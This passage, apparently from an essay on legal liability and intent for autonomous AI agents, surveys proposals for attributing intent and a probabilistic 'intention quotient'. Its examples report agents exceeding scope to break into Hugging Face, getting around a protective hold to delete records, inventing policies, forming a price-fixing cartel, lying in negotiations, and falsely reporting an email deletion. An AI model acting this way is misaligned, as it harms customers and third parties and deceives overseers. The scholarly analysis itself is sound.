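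Harvard Magazine presents the Hugging Face attack as one version of the wolf scenario. The agents did escape control, but OpenAI publicly accepted that they were its own, so they were loose pit bulls by the test of accountability. The difficulty arises because "domesticity" is used for both control and ownership, and an agent can be owned without being controlled. A dog that slips its lead still has an owner, who may be accountable precisely because somebody was careless with the lead.

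The comparison with a dog also makes the human side look simpler than it usually is. One household may have bought, trained and walked the dog, whereas an AI agent commonly has a developer, a deployer and a user who have never met. Each can reasonably point to something the others did.

### When everyone was careful

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a learning machine does harm that its makers could neither predict nor control. As Krook recounts the argument, society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Later philosophers divided the gap into four, which *AUDITA* (2026) lists as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) separates "fatalists", who think the problem has no solution, from "deflationists",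 who think existing institutions can handle it.

Krook illustrates the legal version with a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user intended no crime, and the developer did not foresee one. The agent can't be guilty, because it isn't a legal person, and the people it hired may not have known what they were working on. Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) give a similar example in *Hard AI Crime*, of a trading agent that manipulates markets despite its designer's best efforts. They call such cases "hard AI crimes", in which no human or machine can legitimately be punished.

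Krook works through five scenarios with four parties in each. Of the 20 outcomes, he finds clear criminal liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. Five of those nine belong to the AI agent, which is a party in every scenario and, on Krook's own premises, can never be liable, so counting them overstates the gap. The other four are a better measure of how often the people in his scenarios escape liability, though not of how common such scenarios are.

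Ayres and Balkin have a good reply on the question of who pays. Liability doesn't depend only on whether the manager or the developer was careless. A company also answers for what its agents do on its behalf, and the law would judge the AI agent's conduct by the standard it applies to a human in the same job. The company could therefore have to pay for the 31 deleted records even if everyone who worked on the system had been careful. If the agent's conduct also met that standard, the victim would ordinarily bear the loss, as they would if a careful clerk had made the mistake. The law can impose strict liability where that seems unfair, as it does for some dangerous activities.

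What people can foresee also changes as they learn. Hilbert asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the particular act was. A developer in 2020 might honestly have failed to imagine that its agents would leave a test and break into another company, but such a failure would be much harder to believe after July 2026.

The criminal gap is harder to close. Krook objects that it is unjust to victims and removes any deterrent. Damages can deter companies too, but they don't condemn anyone, and some harms seem to call for condemnation. Yet if nobody was culpable, a conviction would make somebody a scapegoat. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns against the temptation to scapegoat, and adds that there may be no traceable causal connection between an agent's decision and any particular person.

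Krook proposes new offences for people, including strict liability for users who run commonly known risks. *AI Crime*, a research project at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite premise, that AI agents may commit crimes intentionally. It holds that agents, like children, are not culpable, so the only candidates for punishment are people who delegate carelessly or fail to build in a mechanism for obeying the law.

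Deterrence might be another reason to focus on people. *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan as saying that "only humans respond to the incentives the law creates". Nerantzi and Sartor disagree, because they think an AI agent could weigh penalties in its decisions and avoid them. But somebody would have to build the agent to do so, and the law would need to give that person a reason to build it that way.

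### When many people each did a little

If several people's choices were each necessary for the refund deletion, then each choice caused the whole loss, and a court can't use causation alone to decide how to divide it. Business ethicists call this the problem of many hands.

Courts have some experience with indivisible harms. Hilbert points to joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any one of those responsible. He also suggests borrowing from schemes for other risky industries. American law on polluted sites makes each contributor liable for its share of the clean-up unless it proves that it should pay less. Nuclear operators pay into a common insurance fund. A tax on vaccines finances a fund that compensates people for injuries, and about 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the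 injury.

Such funds would pay victims even if nobody could trace the chain of intentions behind the harm. But Hilbert's theory is appealing because it traces intentions, and the funds would give that up, so a careful developer might pay as much as a reckless one. Hilbert accepts that the funds can only supplement liability based on fault.

Agents with no identifiable owner are a harder case, since there may be no one to trace. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) objects that treating a machine as an instrument makes sense only if somebody is operating it, and that an ownerless agent might keep running for a long time. Weinstock thinks long chains of subagents could also lose any link to a human principal. Defenders of the view can reply that agents should therefore be required to have owners. Rajagopalan, in work summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues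 that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols and rivers, have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. Registration and collars could give AI agents a similar human contact, but only if the people running them comply.

In more ordinary cases, many people could be to blame, and dividing the blame among them may still require explaining the agent's behaviour. If the refund agent deleted the records because training had rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, much of the responsibility belongs to the developer. It belongs to the company instead if the company had mislabelled the delete command as "archive". To choose between these, a court needs evidence about why the agent sent the command, but it doesn't need to decide whether the agent had a guilty mind. Because the developer usually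 holds most of that evidence, Hilbert would have courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the developer proves that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

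## The view that law can treat an agent's conduct as intentional

Courts can convict a company of a crime that requires intent, although a company has no mind. They usually do this by treating an employee's state of mind as the company's own. Gervais and Nay think a judge could similarly treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without deciding whether the agent has a mind. A human or a company would still be responsible for the harm. They reject both the view that an agent's behaviour has no bearing on intent, because only people can have intentions, and the view that sufficiently autonomous agents should become legal persons.

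### Intent without a mind

In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct would have seemed serious to a reasonable buyer, whatever he privately thought. American statutes on electronic commerce also recognise contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning software that can conclude a deal without anyone reviewing it. Gervais and Nay say that deciding to use the software for such deals supplies the necessary intent.

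Criminal courts also construct intent when they treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court approved adding together what different employees knew and treating the total as the bank's knowledge. Gervais and Nay conclude that intent is a tool courts use to decide, for example, which agreements bind people and how much blame someone deserves. They would have courts ask whether the tool is useful when an AI agent acts.

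The philosopher John Searle argued that any purpose a computer seems to have comes from the people who designed it. Gervais and Nay reply that this matters little in court, since a company's intent also comes from people.

They also separate three layers that they think people confuse. Status concerns whether something is a legal person with rights. Attribution concerns who is treated in law as having acted, and with what intent. Governance covers practical arrangements such as regulation, insurance and compensation. A court could treat the refund agent's deletion as an intentional act of the mail-order company without giving the agent any rights.

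One objection is that treating an agent's conduct as intentional effectively makes the agent a legal person. Gervais and Nay answer that attribution applies to one legal doctrine at a time, so a finding in a product liability case would not make the agent guilty of a crime or able to own property. Responsibility also falls on someone other than the agent. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm acquired no rights or duties when a federal appeals court held that the algorithm's recommendation of a "Blackout Challenge" video to a user was TikTok's own expressive conduct.

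### Five factors and a chatbot

Gervais and Nay's main example is *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a lawsuit over the death of a fourteen-year-old boy who had become intensely attached to a chatbot. According to the complaint, the company had designed the chatbot to respond with empathy and encourage long conversations, and failed to direct the boy to help when he expressed suicidal thoughts. He killed himself shortly afterwards. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the case to continue. Gervais and Nay use the case to explain some of the five factors they want courts to consider, but all five can be applied to it.

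The first factor is autonomy, measured by the gap between what people told a system to do and what it did. No employee wrote or approved the chatbot's replies, which favours treating its conduct as intentional, although the company argued that it merely responded to the user's prompts. The second factor is goal persistence, meaning that a system keeps working towards a result and changes its method when something gets in the way. The evidence for this is weaker, because the chatbot allegedly carried on much as before when the boy mentioned suicide, and that suggests a goal less strongly than finding a way around an obstacle would.

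The third factor, induced reliance, is the most important one in *Garcia*. Gervais and Nay don't think developers who design a system to win people's trust or affection can call the resulting dependence an accident. The fourth factor is opacity. If even the developer can't explain what a system did, a victim will rarely be able to prove that somebody intended it, so Gervais and Nay would let courts draw conclusions against a company that can't reconstruct its system's behaviour. The last factor is deployment context. They would set a lower threshold in areas such as finance and healthcare, and for systems used by children, such as the one in *Garcia*.

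Applied this way, the factors suggest that the boy's dependence was an aim of the chatbot's design and that the company should answer for it on that basis. They do not imply that the chatbot wanted him to die. However, the claims in *Garcia* were for negligence, product liability and wrongful death, and the plaintiff did not have to show that anyone intended harm. The case is good evidence that a court can examine how an AI system behaves without first settling whether it is conscious, but much weaker evidence that courts will treat such behaviour as intentional. Gervais and Nay themselves warn against reading too much into it.

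They also would not find an agent guilty of a crime, because punishment makes sense only for something that people can meaningfully blame. In criminal cases they would instead ask whether the people who deployed the agent knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. The agent's persistence is evidence of what those people knew. A company that has watched its agents repeatedly get around obstacles can't easily claim to be surprised when they do it again, and a company that refused to test them might be wilfully blind.

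### Using the agent as evidence about people

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) reach a similar result by treating features of the agent as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and took care to prevent. They don't ask courts to treat the agent's conduct as intentional. They call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction, in contrast to corporate personhood, which can shield the people behind a company from liability.

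The first feature is goal-directedness, a proxy for intent. A court would look at what the developer rewarded in training and at the data used to adapt the model. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. A broad goal such as maximising engagement "at all costs" would point to recklessness or negligence.

Mukherjee and Chang use predictive processing as the proxy for foresight. Some systems record warnings or risk scores before they act, and Mukherjee and Chang argue that a developer can't call a harm unforeseeable if its own system predicted it. They would also treat what the model learned from its training data, such as documents about privacy or copyright, as evidence of foresight.

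Safety architecture is the proxy for care. Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the mail-order company could have required a person to confirm every deletion, at a cost of $2,000 a year. If there was a 5% chance each year of losing records worth $100,000, the expected loss was $5,000, and leaving out the confirmation step was careless.

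Mukherjee and Chang divide responsibility by drawing a graph in which each person, company and AI agent is a point, and arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label for the kind of influence and a weight of heavy, moderate or light, which depends on the three features. The AI agents appear in the graph but can't be liable.

The first test of this approach is an invented agent called CreatorBot. A user asks it for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer's arrow is heavy because the developer rewarded speed above legal compliance and the system's logs contained warnings about infringement. The user's arrow is light if he made only that innocent request, but heavy if he told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions.

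One of their five real cases concerns RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US government sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data and followed recommendations that pushed rents above the competitive level. The law on price-fixing requires an agreement, which is hard to prove if the landlords never discussed prices with one another.

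Mukherjee and Chang give a heavy weight to the arrow from RealPage to its software. As evidence of RealPage's goal, they cite the government's allegation that "RealPage replaces competition with coordination". On foresight, they argue that RealPage should have known what the arrangement was for, because the software relied on data that competitors could not lawfully have exchanged directly. On care, they cite allegations that landlords had to justify departing from a recommended rent and that disagreements went to "pricing advisors". They treat the landlords' decision to hand over their pricing to a shared system as the agreement itself.

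The graph explains RealPage's share of the fault better than the landlords', because Mukherjee and Chang assign no weight to the landlords' arrows. Their housing discrimination case divides fault more clearly. Rental applicants alleged that scores from the company SafeRent disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people, particularly those with housing vouchers. One arrow runs from SafeRent to the software for designing the score, and another runs from the landlord to the software for choosing to rely on it. The vendor's mistake therefore doesn't excuse the landlord. But this kind of discrimination claim requires no proof of intent, so the case can't show whether goal-directedness is a good proxy for intent.

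In the RealPage case, much of the evidence is about what people did, such as collecting confidential data and pressing landlords to comply. A court could infer RealPage's purpose from that without treating the software as having a goal. The proxy would matter more where an agent did something nobody had planned, but it is less reliable there. For example, OpenAI never decided to reward cheating, but its training sometimes rewarded it anyway. A court would have to look beyond the intended objective to what training actually rewarded to discover this, and even then it would not learn what anyone at OpenAI intended.

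Mukherjee and Chang accept that some new behaviours may be impossible to trace to a particular design choice. In their view, nobody is at fault if the safeguards were sound and neither reasonable inquiry nor the system's own predictions revealed the risk. That exception could be very narrow, because training data drawn from much of the internet includes text about almost every legal risk. If courts attributed knowledge of all that information to the developer, hardly any harm would be unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang leave the courts to decide how much knowledge to attribute.

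### Deception that nobody ordered

Both proposals would matter most if agents regularly did things that would be intentional wrongs if a person did them. *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) cites a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement in which agents misrepresented product defects, fabricated company policies and coordinated prices without instructions to do so. The study closely matches, and is probably the same work as, experiments that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs, which tests AI models in business settings.

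Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes a study in which Soltes and Jung had 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each run a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Some worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

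Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation, or cited company policies that did not exist. Three formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up after one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war". Soltes says the agents committed this misconduct deliberately to make money. He also says their reasoning logs can sometimes be read as resembling *mens rea*, which is more cautious than Nair's statement that the agents were "developing internal intent".

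The word "deliberately" fits the cartel better than it fits some of the refused refunds. The agents paid for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. In their logs, they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. A clerk who stopped reading complaints to save time would be neglecting customers rather than lying to them. The same agent could therefore act in ways that resemble different states of mind, and a single verdict on its intent would hide this.

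The Gazette gives examples but no rates, so it is hard to tell how many of the 20 models behaved badly, or how often. The study was still under peer review. Soltes and Jung also didn't forbid misconduct in their instructions. A careful company presumably would, though many real instructions omit this too.

Gervais and Nay had pairs of agents negotiate a software licence. In 100 sessions every pair reached agreement, and the agents consistently misrepresented their positions, for example by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions. Many human negotiators do the same, and a manager who asked for the lowest price might not mind, but he is less likely to approve of an agent telling a customer about a refund policy that doesn't exist.

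Suppose the customer sues for deceit, which generally requires that somebody knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. No human at the company had seen the statement. Gervais and Nay note that agency law generally binds a principal to misrepresentations that its agent makes within the agent's authority. If a court treated the AI agent's statement as intentional, the customer could use that rule without proving that somebody supervised the agent carelessly.

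Ayres and Balkin's presumption that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions might also help this customer, but it would apply equally to a lie and a foreseeable error. Gervais and Nay's proposed factors would at least let the company argue that its agent had made an honest mistake, for instance by showing that the agent had misread an old policy document.

### Charging a company with its agent's intent

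*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written soon after the attack on Hugging Face, goes further than Gervais and Nay and includes criminal law. Under its proposal, anyone who deploys an AI model would be liable for everything the model does, as if they had done it personally. If an offence requires intent, the court would ask whether the AI had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. OpenAI would be liable as though the company itself had broken into Hugging Face. Google would be liable if it ran another company's model, but Anthropic would be liable if it rented Google's hardware to run Claude.

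The phrase "no-fault" is slightly misleading, because a prosecutor would still have to prove the agent's state of mind, though not the company's. This might be easier than it sounds in the Hugging Face case, because American law on computer intrusion generally punishes intentional access without authorisation. A court might therefore not need to decide whether the agents wanted the answers or information about the scorer. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and went ahead, and a prosecutor could treat that acknowledgement as close to a confession.

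The court would then have to decide whether one such agent among roughly 700 was enough. It could pool the agents' knowledge, as the appeals court did with the employees of the Bank of New England. That would let it combine one agent's awareness that the attack was unauthorised with another agent's break-in, and hold OpenAI responsible for a state of mind that no individual agent had.

The main argument for the proposal is that the party best able to prevent harm should bear all the responsibility for it, because it will then spend money on prevention instead of on paperwork showing it was blameless. One commenter adds that a negligence rule may discourage companies from looking for risks, because whatever they find could later be used against them. This is also a problem for Mukherjee and Chang, who would use a system's recorded warnings as evidence of what its developer knew, because a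 developer could respond by recording fewer warnings. Gervais and Nay would partly address this by counting missing records and a refusal to test against the company.

Other commenters object to criminal liability. One writes that if a dog bites somebody, its owner should pay for the stitches, but it would be absurd to treat the owner as if he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author replies that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog. Another commenter points out that companies are rarely prosecuted for a single offence by a junior employee, because state law usually doesn't allow it and federal guidelines discourage it. On this account, OpenAI would probably have escaped prosecution even if a human employee had attacked Hugging Face.

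That reply weakens the proposal considerably, but it leaves out the employee, who could be prosecuted and would probably lose his job. A model may face no equivalent consequence. One commenter would therefore ban a model and closely related models until the developer had made them safer. Critics reply that a ban would punish businesses that had built products on the model and done nothing wrong.

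The post predicts that most penalties would be fines and favours leniency for individuals who run their own models. Civil liability might then be enough, and people who wanted to avoid prison could set up a shell company to run the AI. The post's best answer is that existing law is too unclear for companies to know what they could be prosecuted for. That is a reason to write clearer offences, but those offences need not depend on the agent's intent.

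### Finding intent or justifying liability

If two copies of the same agent sent the same false message, one to an investment fund and the other to a thirteen-year-old, a court applying the five factors might treat only the second message as intentional. The child's age is not evidence of what the agent was aiming at, though there may be good reasons to make the company pay more readily when the victim is a child.

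Opacity raises the same difficulty, since a random fault can be as hard to explain as a plan. Induced reliance is mostly evidence about the designers. Only autonomy and goal persistence describe conduct that could show what the agent was trying to do. A critic could therefore say that courts would first decide that a company ought to pay and then call its agent's conduct intentional to justify the decision.

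Gervais and Nay largely accept this description. They say that the factors justify attribution for particular legal purposes and do not establish intent "metaphysically", and they regard it as an advantage that the same conduct could be intentional in tort law but not in criminal law. Their position is consistent, but as they explain, a defendant who acts intentionally faces broader liability, has fewer defences and may have to pay punitive damages. A company could therefore pay more because its system was hard to understand, even if the system malfunctioned.

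The comparison with companies is of limited help here because, as Mukherjee and Chang observe, corporate criminal liability still presupposes a culpable human whose intent a court can attribute to the company. Even the Bank of New England's collective knowledge consisted of what its employees knew. In cases of in-between behaviour there is no such person, so the intent would have to be the agent's own, and whether an agent can have intent is disputed. Contract law offers a better precedent, because courts there rely on how conduct appears to the other party. The functional argument is therefore strong for an agent that agrees to a price and much weaker for one that appears to commit a crime.

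A court could avoid some of the circularity by considering the factors in two steps. It would first use autonomy and persistence to decide whether the agent's conduct was directed at a result. It would consider reliance, opacity and context only after that, to decide who should bear the loss and how much proof to demand. The child's age could then affect what the company owed, but the court could not use it to treat a malfunction as a deliberate act.

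### Purpose or blind optimisation

This approach depends on persistence being good evidence of purpose, as it often is in people. A man who tries the front door of a house, finds it locked and leaves may have had the wrong address. If he then tries the windows, that explanation is much harder to believe.

To test for this kind of behaviour, Gervais and Nay asked an AI agent to build a web server with a login system while they introduced one failure after another, such as missing software and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different objective. It hardly ever repeated a failed command, and it sometimes rewrote the program in another language. It completed the job most often when all four kinds of failure were present. Gervais and Nay attribute this to the agent abandoning small repairs and starting again with a new design.

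As with clean reruns of the refund job, 50 trials without a change of objective don't show that the agent never changes it. An agent that changed its objective in 5.8% of trials would still complete all 50 without a change about one time in twenty. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, also designed and ran the experiments and first evaluated the results, with little human steering.

A bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison with a program that nobody thinks has purposes. A car's navigation system keeps its destination and finds another route when a road is closed, so it would score perfectly on goal persistence every time. Persistence can therefore show that behaviour was not random, but it can't distinguish an agent that understands what it is doing from one that optimises without understanding.

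Gervais and Nay could reply that courts don't need to make that distinction. If a navigation system kept sending lorries over a weak bridge, its persistence would make the next accident foreseeable, and its maker would have to do something about it. Mukherjee and Chang need the distinction even less, because the purpose they look for belongs to the developer. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that the agent's own conduct was intentional. They use persistence as evidence of human fault, and people who believe that only humans can have intentions would also accept that.

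The kind of obstacle may be more informative. Gervais and Nay used technical failures, and nobody objects when an agent works around a missing file. But the hold on the 31 customer records was there to protect them. If the refund agent recognised this and got around the hold anyway, its conduct would look much more like a person's disregard for a known risk. It would have been just as persistent if it had treated the hold as one more fault to repair, without recognising that the hold protected the records.

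An agent's persistence also doesn't show which of several results it intended, such as an empty queue or a ruined fraud inquiry. Researchers who define intent formally try to tell these results apart by asking whether the agent would have acted differently if its action had not produced a given one.

JD Supra's *Pandora's Bots* describes a case in which persistence is particularly hard to interpret. Someone who had shared confidential information with an agent by email later asked it to delete the message. The agent had no means of deleting a single email, so it wiped its owner's entire mail system and reported that the information was gone, though it was still available through the email provider's website. The agent had kept its objective and found another method when the obvious one was unavailable, which is what Gervais and Nay look for. But the method was a serious blunder, and a court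 couldn't tell from persistence alone whether the false report was a lie or part of the same mistake.

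## The view that intent can be defined and measured in behaviour

English judges rarely tell juries what "intent" means. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes Lord Bridge's advice in a 1985 case that a judge should avoid elaborating on the word and leave it to the jury's good sense. This advice helps much less with software than with human defendants. Some researchers have therefore tried to define intent precisely enough for an investigator to test for it in a machine, and a few have proposed ways to measure it.

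### Ashton's four kinds of intent

Ashton takes his definitions from criminal law, mainly English, because he wants a programmer's idea of what a program intends to match what a court would probably decide. The definitions apply only to a program that can choose between actions, predict their effects and prefer some outcomes to others.

An agent *directly* intends a result if it aims at that result, foresees that its action could cause it, and could have done something else. The result need not be likely. In Ashton's example, an assassin fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but if he hits his target, he intended to. Otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. The result need not even be possible, because English law judges an attempted crime on the facts as the accused believed them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could therefore have intended to fool a check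 on their answers, even if METR is right that OpenAI ran no such check.

Anything an agent has to bring about to reach its aim also counts as directly intended. Ashton calls this *means-end* intent. In a 1960 English case, a man who bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official. Likewise, if the refund agent deleted 31 customer records to empty the queue, it intended to delete them.

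Side effects are harder. Suppose a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance money. He has no wish to kill the passengers, but he knows that they will almost certainly die if the bomb explodes. Lawyers call this *oblique* intent. It can be enough for murder in England, and it roughly corresponds to knowledge in the Model Penal Code. Now suppose that the bomb is unreliable and explodes only one time in ten. Then

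P(deaths | he plants the bomb) = 0.1

P(deaths | the bomb explodes) = 1

Ashton counts a side effect as obliquely intended if the agent believes it is almost certain to follow either from the action or from the success of the plan. The bomber therefore obliquely intends the deaths, although he thinks they probably won't happen.

An agent has *ulterior* intent if it is committed to acting in a certain way should some future situation arise, and would intend the result of doing so. Two hunters would have it, for example, if they agreed that one of them would shoot whatever came out of the bushes, even if they could see that it was a person. A program that no longer learns arguably has such a commitment for every situation it could meet. Ashton points out the odd consequence that a program with a criminal response to one rare situation might already be committing an offence on the day somebody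 deploys it.

These definitions separate the three results of the refund agent's command. If the agent was trying to empty the queue, it directly intended that result and intended the missing records as a means to it. It obliquely intended to ruin the fraud inquiry only if the agent was practically certain the command would do so. If it treated the hold as one more technical fault, it didn't intend to ruin the inquiry, either directly or obliquely.

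The weak point is how an investigator would discover the aim. Ashton hopes that courts can look inside a program, which they can't do with a person, but he accepts that some programs learn to act well without explicitly predicting what their actions will cause. He therefore lets investigators infer an aim whenever the agent could foresee that another available action was less likely to cause the result. He compares this to inferring that someone who fires a gun at another person's head meant to harm them.

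That rule is much too broad. A delivery robot could always have stayed in its depot, where it would be less likely to hit anybody, so every foreseeable collision would count as directly intended. The deaths on the plane would also count as directly intended, since not planting the bomb was safer. The rule would therefore remove the distinction between direct and oblique intent. Investigators need to know how strongly an agent's behaviour favours a result, as well as whether it had a safer option.

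### Between the best and the worst an agent could do

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of intent. The investigator first builds a model of the agent's surroundings called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (each describing one complete situation), a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in every state.

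The investigator then picks an event, such as a collision, and a program called a probabilistic model checker calculates three chances of reaching it from a given state. P_max is the highest chance that any policy could achieve, P_min is the lowest, and P_agent is the chance under the agent's own policy. Two numbers follow from these:

scope of agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

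The scope of agency is how much the agent can affect whether the event happens. The intention quotient is where the agent's policy falls within that range, from 0 for the policy that best avoids the event to 1 for the policy that best brings it about.

Suppose a warehouse robot built to knock over a shelf would succeed with probability 0.8, while the most careful robot possible would still knock it over with probability 0.2. The difference, 0.6, is the scope of agency. If the actual robot's probability is 0.74, its quotient is (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9, so it behaves almost like a robot built to do damage. This does not mean there is a 90% probability that it intended to. The quotient also depends on how well a careful robot could have avoided the shelf. On a floor so crowded that the most careful robot had a 0.7 probability of knocking it over, the scope would be 0.1 and the same 0.74 would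 give a quotient of only 0.4.

To score a whole action sequence, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the quotients, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more control. Suppose that a second later the robot's chance of hitting the shelf is 0.3, and that the lowest and highest possible chances are 0.3 and 0.5. The quotient is then 0 and the scope is 0.2, a third of what it was. The earlier moment therefore counts three times as much, and the weighted average is 0.675, compared with an unweighted average of 0.45. The average scope is 0.4.

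An investigator sets thresholds to turn these averages into a verdict. In their experiment, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treated a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intent and one of at most 0.25 as evidence against it, in both cases only if the average scope was at least 0.5. The warehouse robot would get no verdict, because its average quotient is between the thresholds and its average scope is below 0.5.

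An agent that intends a result may still score below 1. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), gives three reasons: the agent's training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have learned in an environment slightly different from the one it acts in.

### Ruling out luck

A policy whose actions were chosen at random, with no goal, could also score highly. If hitting the shelf depended on a single choice between two actions, half of all random policies would contain the harmful one and score 1. Ashton makes the related point that programs that are still learning often try actions at random to see what happens, so it is hard to say that they intend the results.

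Cano Córdoba and colleagues check whether a harmful choice was due to luck by examining counterfactual scenarios, which are versions of the event with some details changed. A policy that chose at random between two options in each of ten scenarios would make the harmful choice in all ten only about once in a thousand times. An expert can choose what to change, or a program can generate scenarios within set limits. These scenarios also help when the agent had little control over the original event, because it may have more control in some of them.

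The researchers tried this on a simulated accident. A pedestrian steps onto a crossing, a parked truck blocks the driver's view, the road is slippery, and a self-driving car hits the pedestrian. For the original accident, the car's quotient was 0.73, which means it behaved much like a car trying to hit the pedestrian. But its scope was only 0.18. No way of driving would have changed the odds of a collision by much, so there was not enough evidence to judge the car's intent.

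They then varied how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there, adding five scenarios at a time. With 20 variations and the original, the average quotient reached 0.84 and the average scope 0.50, just enough for a finding of intent. They analysed two other cars the same way. One scored 0.14, which was clear evidence against intent. The other settled at about 0.53, and the method stopped after 100 scenarios without reaching a verdict.

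According to Cano Córdoba's thesis, he and his colleagues programmed the high-scoring car to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The middle-scoring car was a reckless driver that took no account of the pedestrian, and the low-scoring car was cautious. The scores therefore correctly ranked cars whose purposes the researchers already knew. Cano Córdoba says that a more thorough validation would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same drivers, which he did not do. He also describes the thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary.

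Cano Córdoba suggests adapting the quotient's thresholds to the standard of proof, so that a criminal court could require a higher score than a civil one. But "beyond reasonable doubt" describes how sure the jury is, whereas the quotient describes how the agent behaved. A court could be certain that an agent scored 0.6 and still not know whether it acted with intent. He says recklessness and negligence produce middling scores, but a deliberate attempt by a badly trained agent might produce one too.

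A more serious limit is that the model leaves out the agent's beliefs. Cano Córdoba imagines a car with a faulty camera that confuses 30 with 80 on speed signs. The car accelerates to 80 in every 30 km/h zone, so its behaviour counts as strong evidence of intentional speeding, although it is trying to obey the limit. Counterfactual scenarios wouldn't help, because the car makes the same mistake each time. He replies that for other road users the car is functionally equivalent to one that speeds deliberately. That is a good reason to take the car off the road, but it doesn't show that the car meant to break the law. Similarly, if the mail-order company had mislabelled the delete command as "archive", the refund agent would score as though it had intended to delete the records.

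### Taking away the reason to act

The quotient can't separate results that always occur together. Whenever the refund agent deletes the 31 records, the queue empties and the fraud inquiry suffers, so all three results would get much the same score. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell them apart. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. Someone who waters her plants to make them grow would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow regardless.

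In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

In simplified form, an agent that takes action a intends outcome o if there is an alternative action a′ such that

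U(a) ≤ U(a′ with o guaranteed)

where U is the value the agent expects. Suppose that the refund agent values an empty queue at 10 and cares about nothing else. Deleting the records is worth 10 to it.

| Guaranteed anyway | Value of leaving the records alone | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | |
| The queue is empty | 10 | Yes |
| The 31 records are gone | 10, because the requests go with them | Yes, as a means |
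| The fraud inquiry is ruined | 0 | No |

Ward and colleagues refine this for agents with several reasons. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax bill, but she would rather keep her money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Guaranteeing her one benefit whether or not she gives may therefore not make keeping her money as good as giving it. So they look for a set of outcomes that would be enough if guaranteed together, with nothing unnecessary in the set. They conclude that Alice intends all three benefits, but not the newsletter she also receives.

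Ward and colleagues disagree with Ashton about the bomber on the plane. They say he doesn't intend the passengers' deaths, because he would still want to destroy the plane if the passengers were going to die anyway. They also say that they are defining only direct intent. A prosecutor who could win a conviction by proving knowledge would therefore need Ashton's definition as well, and would have to show what the agent expected to happen to the fraud inquiry.

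### From a video game to GPT-4

We can use the table only if we know what the agent values, and we usually don't. Ward and colleagues give a second version, in which an investigator fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always makes the best possible choice, however its surroundings change, and switches policies only when it gains from switching. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

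The clearest application is to CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the far end of each level. Other researchers had trained a program on levels like this and then put the coin directly in front of it. The program ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level as before, so getting the coin had not been enough of a reason for its behaviour. A program trained with coins in many places did change course to collect them, although in the original levels both programs would have looked as though they were after the coin.

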